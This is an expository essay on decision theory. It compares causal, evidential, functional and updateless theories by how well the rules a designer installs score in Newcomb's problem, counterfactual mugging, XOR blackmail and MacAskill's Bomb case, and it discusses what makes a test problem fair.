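If the beliefs are correct, all EDT agents choose the same act because they use the same averages. All CDT agents choose the same act too. If theories also affect outcomes only through the acts agents perform, a theory that prescribes one act to everyone scores what the population would get if everyone performed that act. CDT picks the act with the highest score, so no theory that prescribes one act to everyone can score higher than CDT.

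With the payoffs used earlier for the smoking lesion, CDT scores −4 and EDT scores −5.

The theorem supports CDT less than it may seem to, because it assumes that a theory affects the outcome only through the act it selects. Under that assumption, a theory's score is the causal value of its act, which is what CDT maximises.

CDT can also score lower than a theory that recommends different acts to different people. Suppose smoking is better for 70% of people and abstaining is better for the other 30%. Under CDT everyone smokes, which is the wrong choice for 30% of them. Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises its own utility instead of the population's average, and proves that no theory scores higher under his assumptions. But having correct beliefs is far more demanding under this theory, because each agent must know exactly what it would get from every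 act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to know what is in the box.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

To model Newcomb's problem, let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one. Let Y be 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing and 0 if it forecasts one-boxing. If x is the small prize and z the large one, the agent receives

U = xA + z(1 − Y).

The act can't influence the forecast, because the forecast comes first. The forecast may depend on facts such as the agent's age, sex and education. Sjölander thinks it may also depend on the agent's theory, which might show in eye movements, body language or brain activity. If it does, the theory affects the agent's winnings through the forecast as well as through the act. That would violate the assumption that theories matter only through acts, so the proof that CDT is best would no longer apply.

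The score is now

E(U(d)) = x × P(agent two-boxes under d) + z × [1 − P(predictor forecasts two-boxing under d)].

CDT always two-boxes, and EDT one-boxes if the forecasts correlate well enough with people's choices. Therefore

E(U(CDT)) = x + z × [1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under CDT)]

E(U(EDT)) = z × [1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under EDT)].

Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. Subtracting the second score from the first gives x − zΔ, so CDT scores higher only if

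Δ < x/z.

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage point.

| Rise in the probability of a two-boxing forecast (Δ) | CDT's score minus EDT's |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | −$9,000 |
| 0.98 | −$979,000 |

The last row is for a predictor that is right 99% of the time, whichever theory the designer installs. Greene in effect assumes such a predictor, because he supposes that it forecasts each type of agent accurately. Sjölander leaves open how much the forecast depends on the installed theory, so his measure can favour either theory.

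An EDT agent applies the same threshold to a different quantity. It one-boxes if two-boxing forecasts are more common among people who take both boxes than among people who take one, by more than 0.1 percentage points. That difference reflects a correlation among people as they are, whereas Δ is the effect of changing their decision theory. The two figures agree if nothing influences both the theory and the forecast, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

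Sjölander also assumes that theories prescribing the same act lead to the same forecasts. FDT and a program hard-wired to take one box would then score the same as EDT here. He acknowledges that followers of one theory might be harder to predict than followers of another. This could happen with software, since a short program is much easier to inspect than a large neural network that behaves identically.

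MacDermott and colleagues also represent interventions on what produces an act, but use graphs instead of equations. A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, setting the decision directly disconnects it from the rule, so the forecast stays the same and two-boxing earns more. One-boxing earns more if the intervention sets the rule, because this changes both the decision and the forecast. An experimenter could estimate the rule's effect from data by randomly assigning decision rules to agents.

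Their "decision rule" records only how the agent responds to each possible observation. In a problem with one decision, it is therefore a policy, so two theories that produce the same policy count as one. They also assume in their graph that the forecast depends on the rule, which is what Δ is meant to measure.

### Rules that randomise

A designer could also install a rule that takes both boxes with some probability p. Suppose the probability of a two-boxing forecast depends only on p, and call it q(p). Sjölander shows that the score is then

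xp + z × [1 − q(p)].

Raising p slightly gains x times the increase in p and loses z times the resulting increase in q. The best rule is to always take both boxes if the slope of q with respect to p is below x/z everywhere, and to always take one box if it is above x/z everywhere. Otherwise, the best rule may be a mixture, at a point where the slope equals x/z.

Sjölander calls the rule at such a point the best one, but this is true only if q is getting steeper there. If q is levelling off, the score there is lower than at points on either side, so the designer should also compare the two rules that don't randomise.

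A designer's gain from randomising depends on how the predictor treats it. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, which makes randomising pointless. Neal cites Scott Aaronson's suggestion that the predictor fill the box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box. The slope of q is then 1, a thousand times the threshold, so the agent should always take one box.

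But if the predictor knows the exact probability of each act and forecasts the more likely one, an agent whose rule is to take both boxes 49% of the time will always find the million and will average $1,000,490. Neal likewise finds that randomising can be best when a predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of the agent.

Randomising can help much more when being predicted is always bad for the agent. In Death in Damascus, an agent must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects the agent to go. Greene discusses a variant by Arif Ahmed in which the agent may pay $1 to let an unpredictable coin choose the city. Half the agents that pay survive, while nearly all the others die, so an experiment on theories favours one that recommends paying. An experiment on acts doesn't clearly favour paying, because travelling to Damascus after tossing the coin seems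 to have the same effects as travelling there without tossing it, apart from the lost dollar.

### What the predictor reads

The value of Δ depends on how the predictor works, and Neal argues that the right choice in Newcomb's problem does too. He thinks an agent should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics about categories of people, but may do better by taking only one if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts.

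A predictor could use ordinary technology to sort people by education, birthplace or brain volume, and estimate how many one-boxers each category contains. To get realistic estimates, it would have to watch people who thought they were facing the real problem, which Neal admits would require some deceit.

A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggests that such predictions are feasible. They told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal cautions that these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people.

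His example divides the population into two categories. In the larger, which contains 80% of the population, 5% of members take one box. In the smaller, which contains the remaining 20%, 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It therefore predicts correctly for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

Suppose the categories are levels of education, and participants don't know how their own level affects the forecast. EDT recommends one-boxing, because one-boxers average far more. But installing a theory doesn't change anyone's education, so the predictor still fills about 31% of the boxes whichever theory the designer installs:

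| | Average when people choose for themselves | Average when everyone gets the same theory |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (EDT) | $770,000 | $311,000 |
| Two-boxing (CDT) | $231,000 | $312,000 |

A predictor that read only people's ages would give the same kind of result. Δ is zero, so CDT wins by $1,000.

Defenders of EDT can object that the experiment has changed the problem, because once everyone takes one box, the predictor is right only 31% of the time and no longer fits the usual description of Newcomb's predictor. But it is unclear from that description whether the predictor would also be right about agents whose decision rule has just been replaced. A record of successful forecasts about people who chose for themselves doesn't show that it would, so the designer has to check this separately.

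Neal's own argument for taking both boxes doesn't involve installing a decision rule. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and much else, any of which might explain why the predictor does well. He thinks a participant who knew exactly which background facts linked her choice to the forecast would plainly do best to take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible link, it should also hold when she doesn't know which one is real.

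Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. The participant's choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns about the link, so he thinks different choices can be rational before and after. The average winnings under each installed theory don't settle this disagreement, because Ahmed can accept those figures and still deny that they determine what she should choose.

When the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, Neal recommends one-boxing because the agent might itself be the simulation. One-boxing is also the better rule to install, for the simpler reason that a faithful simulation does whatever the installed rule does, which makes Δ close to 1.

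CDT's advice can differ from the choice that scores best on the installation measure when a predictor detects an agent's rule without simulating the agent. Suppose an interviewer can sometimes recognise a CDT agent by its manner. The agent knows that it isn't a simulation, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Yet one-boxing is the better rule to install if the interviewer's skill changes the forecast for more than one agent in a thousand.

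Neal notes that if the participant is an AI, a predictor could get a perfect forecast by running a copy on a faster computer in the same artificial environment. He doesn't say what the AI should choose. One difficulty is that it's unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings. A designer who wants to know which rule earns more can ignore this question, because the copy responds to the installed rule either way. Since the forecast is perfect, Δ is 1, and a one-boxing rule earns $999,000 more than a two-boxing rule.

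### Installing the rule before or after the forecast

Greene says an experiment on theories should begin when the agent can first adopt a theory, so that the experiment captures all the theory's effects. A theory can't affect a forecast made before the agent could adopt it. If the predictor examines an agent on Monday and the designer replaces the agent's rule on Tuesday, Δ is zero and a two-boxing rule earns $1,000 more than a one-boxing rule.

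A designer could give the agent a one-boxing rule until the predictor has examined it and a two-boxing rule afterwards. If the predictor doesn't suspect the switch, the agent will probably leave with $1,001,000. But a predictor that has studied the designer might expect the switch and leave the opaque box empty. The forecast then depends on the designer's behavior as well as the rule the agent had during the examination.

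Greene describes a similar case in which the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. An experiment on the forecast would then test whatever produced the agent, which he calls an "agent generator", rather than the agent's own decision theory. For software, the generator might be a developer or a training process. The same question of timing applies to a developer, who can influence such a forecast only by adopting a suitable way of choosing rules before the predictor studies her.

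Sometimes the designer won't know whether the forecast has already happened. Suppose the probability that it hasn't is t, and the predictor will be right 99% of the time about any rule it examines. Then Δ is 0.98t, and a one-boxing rule does better if t is greater than about 0.00102, or roughly 0.1%.

Greene finds almost the same threshold in a theory by Christopher Meacham. Meacham's agents are updateless and ignore even the date, so they can't assume the forecast has already been made. If the predictor is almost perfect, such an agent takes both boxes only if it thinks the probability that it is early enough to affect the forecast is below 0.001. Greene thinks this probability may be impossible to specify for an agent with no evidence at all. A designer who knows the date and something about the predictor is better placed to estimate it.

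### Changing one agent or all of them

Sjölander defines his score by setting the theory for an entire population, and he assumes that the agents act independently. If the predictor also judges each agent only by its own features, changing one typical agent's theory has the same average effect on that agent as changing everyone's. But this is no longer true if the predictor learns about one agent by studying others, or if the agents affect one another's winnings.

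In Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor studies a sample of the population and makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every box if most people are one-boxers and leaves every box empty if most are two-boxers. Participants know that the majority is, say, 80%, but not which choice it favours. Each participant's choice is therefore evidence about the majority, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Yet two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, because all the boxes have the same contents.

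A designer who controls a single participant should therefore install a two-boxing rule, but one who controls the whole population before the predictor takes its sample should install a one-boxing rule, because everyone then gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. For an AI system that runs in many copies, the best rule could likewise depend on whether the designer controls one copy or all of them, if others predict each copy from the past behavior of the rest.

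In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agents affect each other's winnings directly. MacDermott and colleagues model the twins' shared source code as a common cause of both policies, so a designer who edits that code before either twin runs it changes both policies. Installing EDT or FDT earns each twin 3, and installing CDT earns each twin 1. The designer can therefore prefer EDT or FDT on ordinary causal grounds, without accepting FDT's view that a twin's policy is a logical consequence of the agent's own.

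If the designer can change only one twin, the other's act stays the same. Switching that one twin from cooperation to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 5 if the other cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if the other defects.

The two results can be far apart in a mixed population. Suppose half the agents follow EDT and half follow CDT, and they meet in random pairs where neither can tell which theory the other follows. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence of what all EDT agents do. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. CDT agents defect. On average, EDT agents get 1.5 and CDT agents get 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

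The owner of a single agent would choose CDT, which earns twice as much as EDT in this population. A company that supplied every agent would choose EDT, because agents earn an average of 3 if they all follow EDT and 1 if they all follow CDT.

The owner's preference changes if the agents can read each other's rules before they choose. An EDT agent then cooperates with other EDT agents but defects against CDT agents, because it knows they will defect. It gets 3 from half its meetings and 1 from the other half, for an average of 2. A CDT agent now gets 1 from every meeting, so the owner of a single agent also does better with EDT.

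## Scoring a whole policy in advance

In the mixed population, an EDT agent that can read its opponents' rules averages 2. This is the value of its policy before anyone knows which opponent it will meet. A designer can score any agent this way, by calculating the expected value of its whole policy from beliefs that don't include anything the agent observes.

Writing π for a policy and o for an observation, the score is

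V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × (expected value of following π after observing o).

In most problems, the best policy by this measure is to take the act that looks best after each observation. This holds whenever the agent's plan for one observation affects neither how likely each observation is nor what the agent receives after a different one. A predictor can break either condition, by changing what the agent sees in response to the plan or by rewarding the agent in one situation for what it would have done in another.

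### Binding and updateless choice

Meacham (2010) arrived at this measure in *Binding and Its Consequences* by considering agents that cannot commit themselves in advance. One of his examples, taken from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece leaves her better off, because one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. CDT and EDT therefore let her accept every piece, and she ends up with −9. A plan to stop after 100 pieces would have given her almost 1.

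Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theories. Meacham replies that a story in which she can bind herself is a different decision problem, with extra options. A theory's success there doesn't excuse its failure here, especially if some other rule avoids the loss without any binding. He constructs such a rule, cohesive decision theory, which tells the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. It selects the strategy S with the highest value of

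CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w).

Here S assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for the possible world w, supposing it follows S, and iu(w) is the value the agent initially places on w.

Meacham counts the agent's current beliefs as part of the decision problem, so a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. The agent can therefore still act on what it learns. It uses its initial beliefs only to determine which strategy is best.

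The formula assumes that the agent will carry out the strategy, and that assumption can be wrong. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Going and staying sober is the best strategy, so cohesive decision theory recommends that she go. A designer who isn't sure that her agent will stick to a plan has to account for that risk separately.

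*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) had already proposed a similar idea for AI systems, which became known as updateless decision theory. Dai imagines a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input and must return an output. The program considers every world it cares about, finds the places where each world runs the program on that input, and picks the output that makes the worlds go best overall. It never sets the probability of a world to zero because of what it has observed.

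Such a program can still learn from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and the program must give the probability that the next ball drawn is red. To get the best average logarithmic score over all the orders in which the balls could come out, it should answer 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as if it had updated its beliefs in the ordinary way.

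Dai's first version chose an output only for the input it had received, which can fail when copies must coordinate. Suppose one copy sees "1" and another sees "2", and both earn a prize if one answers A and the other answers B. Neither answer to "1" is better until the answer to "2" is fixed. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version that avoids this problem. Before reading any input, the program scores every table that lists an output for each possible input. After reading its input, it looks up its answer in the best table, such as "A for 1, B for 2".

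### Seeing the million before choosing

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the forecast concerns only what the agent would do on seeing the million. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these values:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
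| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

An agent following the best policy gives up the extra $1,000 when it sees the million, and gains $10 on average by taking both boxes when the large one is empty.

A small change in the predictor's rule changes the best policy. Meacham discusses a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in which a nearly perfect predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box. An agent that takes one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't would make either forecast come true. Meacham supposes that a stingy predictor would then leave the box empty, so the agent would get only $1,000. The best policy is therefore to take only the large box, even when it is visibly empty. An agent with this policy will almost never see an empty box, though taking only that box would seem absurd to it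 if it did.

The referee's report *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes because doing so guarantees an extra $1,000. One reply comes from Demski (2019), in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, who considers a predictor that runs a perfect simulation of the agent looking at a full box. If the agent might be inside that simulation, seeing the million doesn't show that it is real. Neal's argument for one-boxing then also applies, so even an agent that takes its observations into account has a reason to take one box.

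Demski's case also exposes a technical problem for EDT. If the predictor is perfect, no agent outside the simulation ever sees a full box and takes both. An agent that is sure it isn't simulated therefore has to condition on an event with probability zero, and the usual formula leaves that conditional probability undefined. Conditioning on the policy of taking both boxes avoids this problem, because agents can have that policy even though they never see the million outside the simulation.

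The reply from simulation applies only to predictors that simulate the agent, but the policy measure favours one-boxing however the predictor works, as long as its forecast depends on the policy.

### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, an agent with the best policy usually gets the million. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which an agent can be sure that following the best policy will only cost it money. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

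With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT both refuse at this stage, although both would have agreed to the deal before the toss. It argues that such conflicts matter for AI safety, since a system whose later choices go against its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

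Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than chance. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point that the policy adds to the chance of a "would pay" forecast is worth $50 on average. Paying therefore has a higher expected payoff than refusing if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point. A predictor that is equally accurate about payers and refusers meets this condition if it is right more than 50.5% of the time.

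Nesov's conditions rule out the usual reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't have signed a contract that penalises refusal. It will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics posit, so hardly any other versions of the agent could collect the $10,000. He then asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual counts as winning.

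Paying is the better choice by the policy measure, because the measure still counts the heads case after the agent has learned that heads didn't happen. People who would refuse to pay can accept both the $4,950 and the −$100. They deny that an agent that already knows the result should be guided by the $4,950.

A designer who builds the agent before the toss has no such conflict. If she builds 1,000 agents that pay, she can expect about 500 to gain $10,000 each and the other 500 to lose $100 each. For her, the $4,950 per agent is an ordinary expected profit, whether or not each payment is rational.

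### XOR blackmail

In the two cases so far, the policy measure favours the agent that gives something up, but in XOR blackmail it favours the agent that keeps its money. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning exactly one of two things. A homeowner may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the termites are there and sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter.

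Suppose 1% of houses have termites. A homeowner who would refuse gets the letter only if she has termites. A homeowner who would pay gets it only if she doesn't. For 1,000 homeowners of each kind, the results are as follows:

| Policy | Letters received | Average loss among recipients | Average loss among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 990 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 10 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

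Refusers are better off by $990 on average, since ten houses in each group have termites and only the payers send money to the predictor. Among people who receive the letter, though, payers lose far less. EDT recommends paying because it conditions on both the letter and the act. But paying doesn't protect any house, and as with the prisoner who pays for red lights, the policy of paying mainly creates more occasions when paying looks like good news.

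CDT refuses, because paying can't change whether the house already has termites. FDT refuses too, and Yudkowsky and Soares count its resistance to extortion among its advantages. But scoring whole policies doesn't always favor refusing threats. Suppose the sender writes to every homeowner and releases termites in the houses of those it expects to refuse. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the best policy is to pay. Refusing becomes the best policy again if a reputation for it would stop the sender from writing at all. To score a policy, the designer has to know which of the predictor's actions depend on that policy.

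### Causal and evidential scores for policies

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because Meacham's formula, like other forms of updateless choice, can use either conditioning or intervening. The term ic(w : S) can stand for the probability of w given that the agent follows S, which makes the theory evidential, or for the probability of w as an effect of following S, which makes it causal.

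The two versions agree on the three cases above if the agent's policy is in place before the predictor examines it and the policy causally affects the forecast. They can disagree when the forecast comes first. Meacham, like Greene, considers a predictor that makes its forecast before the agent is born. An evidential score then favours a one-boxing policy by $979,000, while a causal score calculated at any point in the agent's life favours two-boxing by $1,000.

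| | Best act, causal | Best act, evidential | Best policy, causal | Best policy, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with the million in view | Take both | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail after the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Newcomb with a forecast before birth | Take both | Take one | Take both | Take one |

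Dai's program uses yet another kind of supposition, which takes into account the logical consequences of its output, including what any equivalent program would return. It would thus take one box in the last case if the predictor had run such a program. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore name both Dai and Meacham as forerunners of FDT.

A causal score also depends on what it means to intervene on a policy. Everitt and colleagues treat the intervention as setting each of the agent's acts in turn, which doesn't change the hidden facts that a predictor has already read. They prove that scoring a whole policy this way gives the same predictions as intervening on the next act alone, so a designer who uses this model learns nothing new from causal policy scores. In the table's causal column, the policy instead exists before the forecast and influences it.

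Everitt and colleagues also show that considering the whole policy can make an evidential agent less careful. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and an agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before the agent possibly meets a kitten. An agent that conditions only on its next act sees the doctor. An agent that conditions on its whole future policy notes that it wouldn't pet a kitten and takes this as evidence that it is healthy. It therefore stays at home, even though its policy has done nothing to make the parasite less likely.

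Demski once thought that one could solve the problem of what to suppose separately from the problem of ignoring observations, but he came to think this was very likely wrong. He no longer endorses the research programme he built on this idea, though he stands by most of the individual points he made. An agent that updates on what it sees, but thinks it may be in a simulation, can make the same choices as an updateless one. Meacham's formula separates the two problems, but an agent's views about simulation can make it matter less whether the agent ignores its observations.

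### Choosing the earlier standpoint

A score "before any observation" depends on what the agent or designer believes at that point. The $4,950 in counterfactual mugging is calculated for someone who knows the rules of the game but not the result of the toss. Under Nesov's conditions, the agent was never in that position, because it learned the rules and the result together.

Going back to an earlier time, when the agent really didn't know the result, means that it hasn't heard of the game either. It must then consider other strangers it might meet, including one who tosses a coin and, on heads, gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor. Let a be the probability of meeting Nesov's predictor and b the probability of meeting this stranger. The policy of paying beats the policy of refusing by

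$4,950 × a − $5,000 × b.

If the two encounters are equally likely, refusing is the best policy. So on the same measure, paying scores best from one standpoint and refusing scores best from another.

Meacham considers three ways to pick the initial beliefs. They could be the first beliefs the agent ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to favour those over, for example, its last ones. They could be the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence at all, which he finds more attractive. Or they could be the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The second option may not determine a single set of beliefs, since many philosophers think that two rational agents without evidence could have different beliefs.

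The choice is harder when it depends on a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, with an even digit counting as tails. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit expects paying to be worth $4,950 in advance. An ideal reasoner knows the digit without observing anything, so if the digit is even, it values paying at −$100 from the start. Demski notes that updateless decision theory requires fixed starting probabilities, whereas an agent uncertain about mathematics revises its beliefs as it thinks. He now expects attempts to freeze those beliefs as a starting point to fail.

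Meacham has an answer to people who ask why an agent should act on its initial beliefs. If they assume the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected value by current beliefs, they have assumed the theory he rejects. He thinks a version of cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This answers the charge that the theory is obviously irrational, but it doesn't establish which initial beliefs to use.

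A designer has a better answer, because she can use her own beliefs at the time she installs the policy. She doesn't need to imagine an agent without evidence, and she may know enough about the agent's surroundings to estimate a and b. However, the agent inherits her mistakes. She can design the policy so that the agent stops paying predictors that turn out to be frauds, but her beliefs still determine how much evidence of fraud it needs before it stops. Two designers with different beliefs can rank the same two policies in opposite orders without either misusing the measure.

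### The bomb in the left-hand box

In the philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case, from 2019, an agent that follows a good policy loses its life rather than $100. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, and the agent will certainly burn to death if it takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she forecast that the agent would take the right-hand box. If she had forecast the left-hand box, both boxes would be empty. She made her forecast by simulating the agent, with only a one in a trillion trillion chance of error. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

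An agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box, even if it sees a bomb there, will almost certainly find no bomb and pay nothing, while an agent that would take the right-hand box will almost certainly find a bomb in the left-hand one and pay $100. If dying is as bad as losing D dollars, the left-hand policy costs D ÷ 10²⁴ on average, so it is better unless D exceeds $10²⁶. Below that threshold, the measure favours a policy under which an agent would take the bomb even while looking at it. MacAskill thinks this is plainly the wrong choice, since the agent knows it could live by paying $100.

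Defenders of the policy can point out how rarely it leads to disaster. If a trillion trillion agents followed it, one would be expected to die and the rest would each save $100. People take far greater risks of death to save that much. But that is the risk before the forecast. The agent in the story knows that the predictor has already made her one mistake, so its own risk is no longer tiny.

The simulation reply is stronger here than for the transparent boxes. If the predictor shows the bomb to every simulated agent, each agent with the left-hand policy has a simulated version that sees the bomb, while only one real agent in a trillion trillion sees it. An agent with this policy that sees a bomb should therefore suspect that it is the simulation, and that taking the left-hand box will keep the real agent safe. This undermines MacAskill's claim that the agent knows it will die. He could restore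 the claim by giving the predictor an equally accurate method that doesn't involve simulation, but the left-hand policy would still score higher on the policy measure.

MacAskill draws from such cases the general principle that an agent should take the best option when it is certain what each option would bring. A designer can calculate in advance the expected cost of building an agent that obeys this principle, and this cost is one form of regret. In the Bomb case it is about $100, which many designers would gladly pay to avoid building an agent that walks into a fire. In counterfactual mugging it is $4,950. When a million dollars is in plain view and the predictor is right 99% of the time, it is $979,010.

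## Which decision problems make a fair test

An agent that obeys MacAskill's principle loses much more in some cases than in others, so a designer can't estimate the overall loss without knowing which problems her agent will meet. Rankings of decision theories also depend on which problems are used, so anyone who can choose the problems freely can make any theory win.

Suppose a predictor pays $1,000 to every agent that follows theory A and nothing to anyone else. Agents that follow A then do best, whatever A recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first alphabetically. Agents that use it choose badly in most situations, but they do best if a reliable predictor rewards only them.

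A predictor can produce the same effect without looking at anyone's theory. The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* points out that two theories that really differ must recommend different acts in at least one situation. A predictor can simulate the agent in that situation and put $1,000,000 in an envelope only if the agent does what theory B recommends. The agent then chooses between this envelope and one that always holds $1,000. Followers of B get $1,000,000 and followers of A get $1,000, but a predictor that rewarded the act A recommends would reverse the result.

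The post compares this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which no strategy does best against every opponent. A strategy that ever cooperates earns less than it could have against an opponent that always defects, and one that opens with defection earns less than it could have against an opponent that never forgives a defection. Ranking decision theories, like ranking strategies, requires a rule for which tests count and how much weight each one gets.

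### The fairness condition

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win everywhere. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems, which they define informally by two conditions:

1. The agent's beliefs are accurate.
2. The outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand.

In the manuscript quoted in *On Functional Decision Theory*, behaviour also includes what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. This matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where some agents never see the million.

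The first condition excludes cases where an agent loses because it trusted a fraudulent predictor. The second excludes predictors that pay agents for using a particular theory. It also excludes the predictor with the envelopes, which pays agents for how they behave in a different problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Newcomb's problem passes because the predictor's payout doesn't depend on why an agent takes one box.

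Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, just as the alphabetical predictor does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we already know from its results on other problems that alphabetical decision theory is bad. Nobody can assume that FDT is bad when the dispute is over whether it is rational.

Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) base their claims about its performance on worked examples, including Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, the twin prisoner's dilemma and XOR blackmail. They have not found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they have not proved that none exists, and they say they lack a formal definition of fairness.

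One of their own examples shows why a fair problem is hard to define. Fiona, an agent that follows FDT, plays a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona. She always loses, while agents that follow CDT or EDT might win. Yet the punishment depends only on the player's act. If the copy goes left, anyone who goes right escapes, whatever theory they follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with that of a CDT agent that has to act differently from its own copy. That agent would also lose. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general. Until someone does, FDT's clean record depends partly on their judgement about which losses to disregard.

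*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses a less contrived game, credited to Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so and gets $1.

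A program that always writes 5 would get $5 from a human who knew about it and wanted as much money as possible. The better predictor can therefore earn less than this simple program, even though the payments depend only on the numbers the players write. Soares and Fallenstein find the result uncomfortable. Their agent works by searching for proofs, so its loss doesn't show that every version of FDT would lose in the same way, but it does make the claim about fair problems harder to accept without further argument.

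### Three readings of "depends on"

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the second condition is ambiguous. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the agent's winnings depend partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. A defender of EDT can say that the outcome depends on whatever varies with the agent's act, and by that standard EDT will often outperform FDT. Schwarz grants that on one reading, FDT agents do better over the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

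Read strictly, the condition would exclude even a bet on a coin, because the winnings depend on how the coin lands. A more useful version lets background facts affect the outcome but specifies which of them stay the same when the agent's behaviour changes. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion then give these results, using the payoffs from earlier:

| Reading of "depends on" | Better act in Newcomb's problem | Better act in the smoking lesion | Theory that recommends both |
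|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Smoking, by 1 | CDT |
| Evidential | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Abstaining, by 5 | EDT |
| Functional | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Smoking, by 1 | FDT |

The causal reading holds both the box and the gene fixed, the functional reading holds only the gene fixed, and the evidential reading lets both vary. Wells uses a different argument, but his requirement that all players have the same odds of success also excludes Newcomb's problem.

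Yudkowsky and Soares argue for treating Newcomb's problem and the smoking gene problem differently. A defender of CDT can partly accept their argument, because CDT itself distinguishes the two problems when an agent is offered binding commitments. A CDT agent will commit to taking one box if the commitment takes effect before the forecast, because that makes the million more likely. It will refuse to commit to giving up smoking, because in that problem giving up smoking doesn't prevent cancer.

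However, once the forecast has been made, a CDT agent has no reason to accept the first commitment either. The argument for counting Newcomb's problem as fair applies to someone choosing a rule in advance, but not to an agent already facing the boxes.

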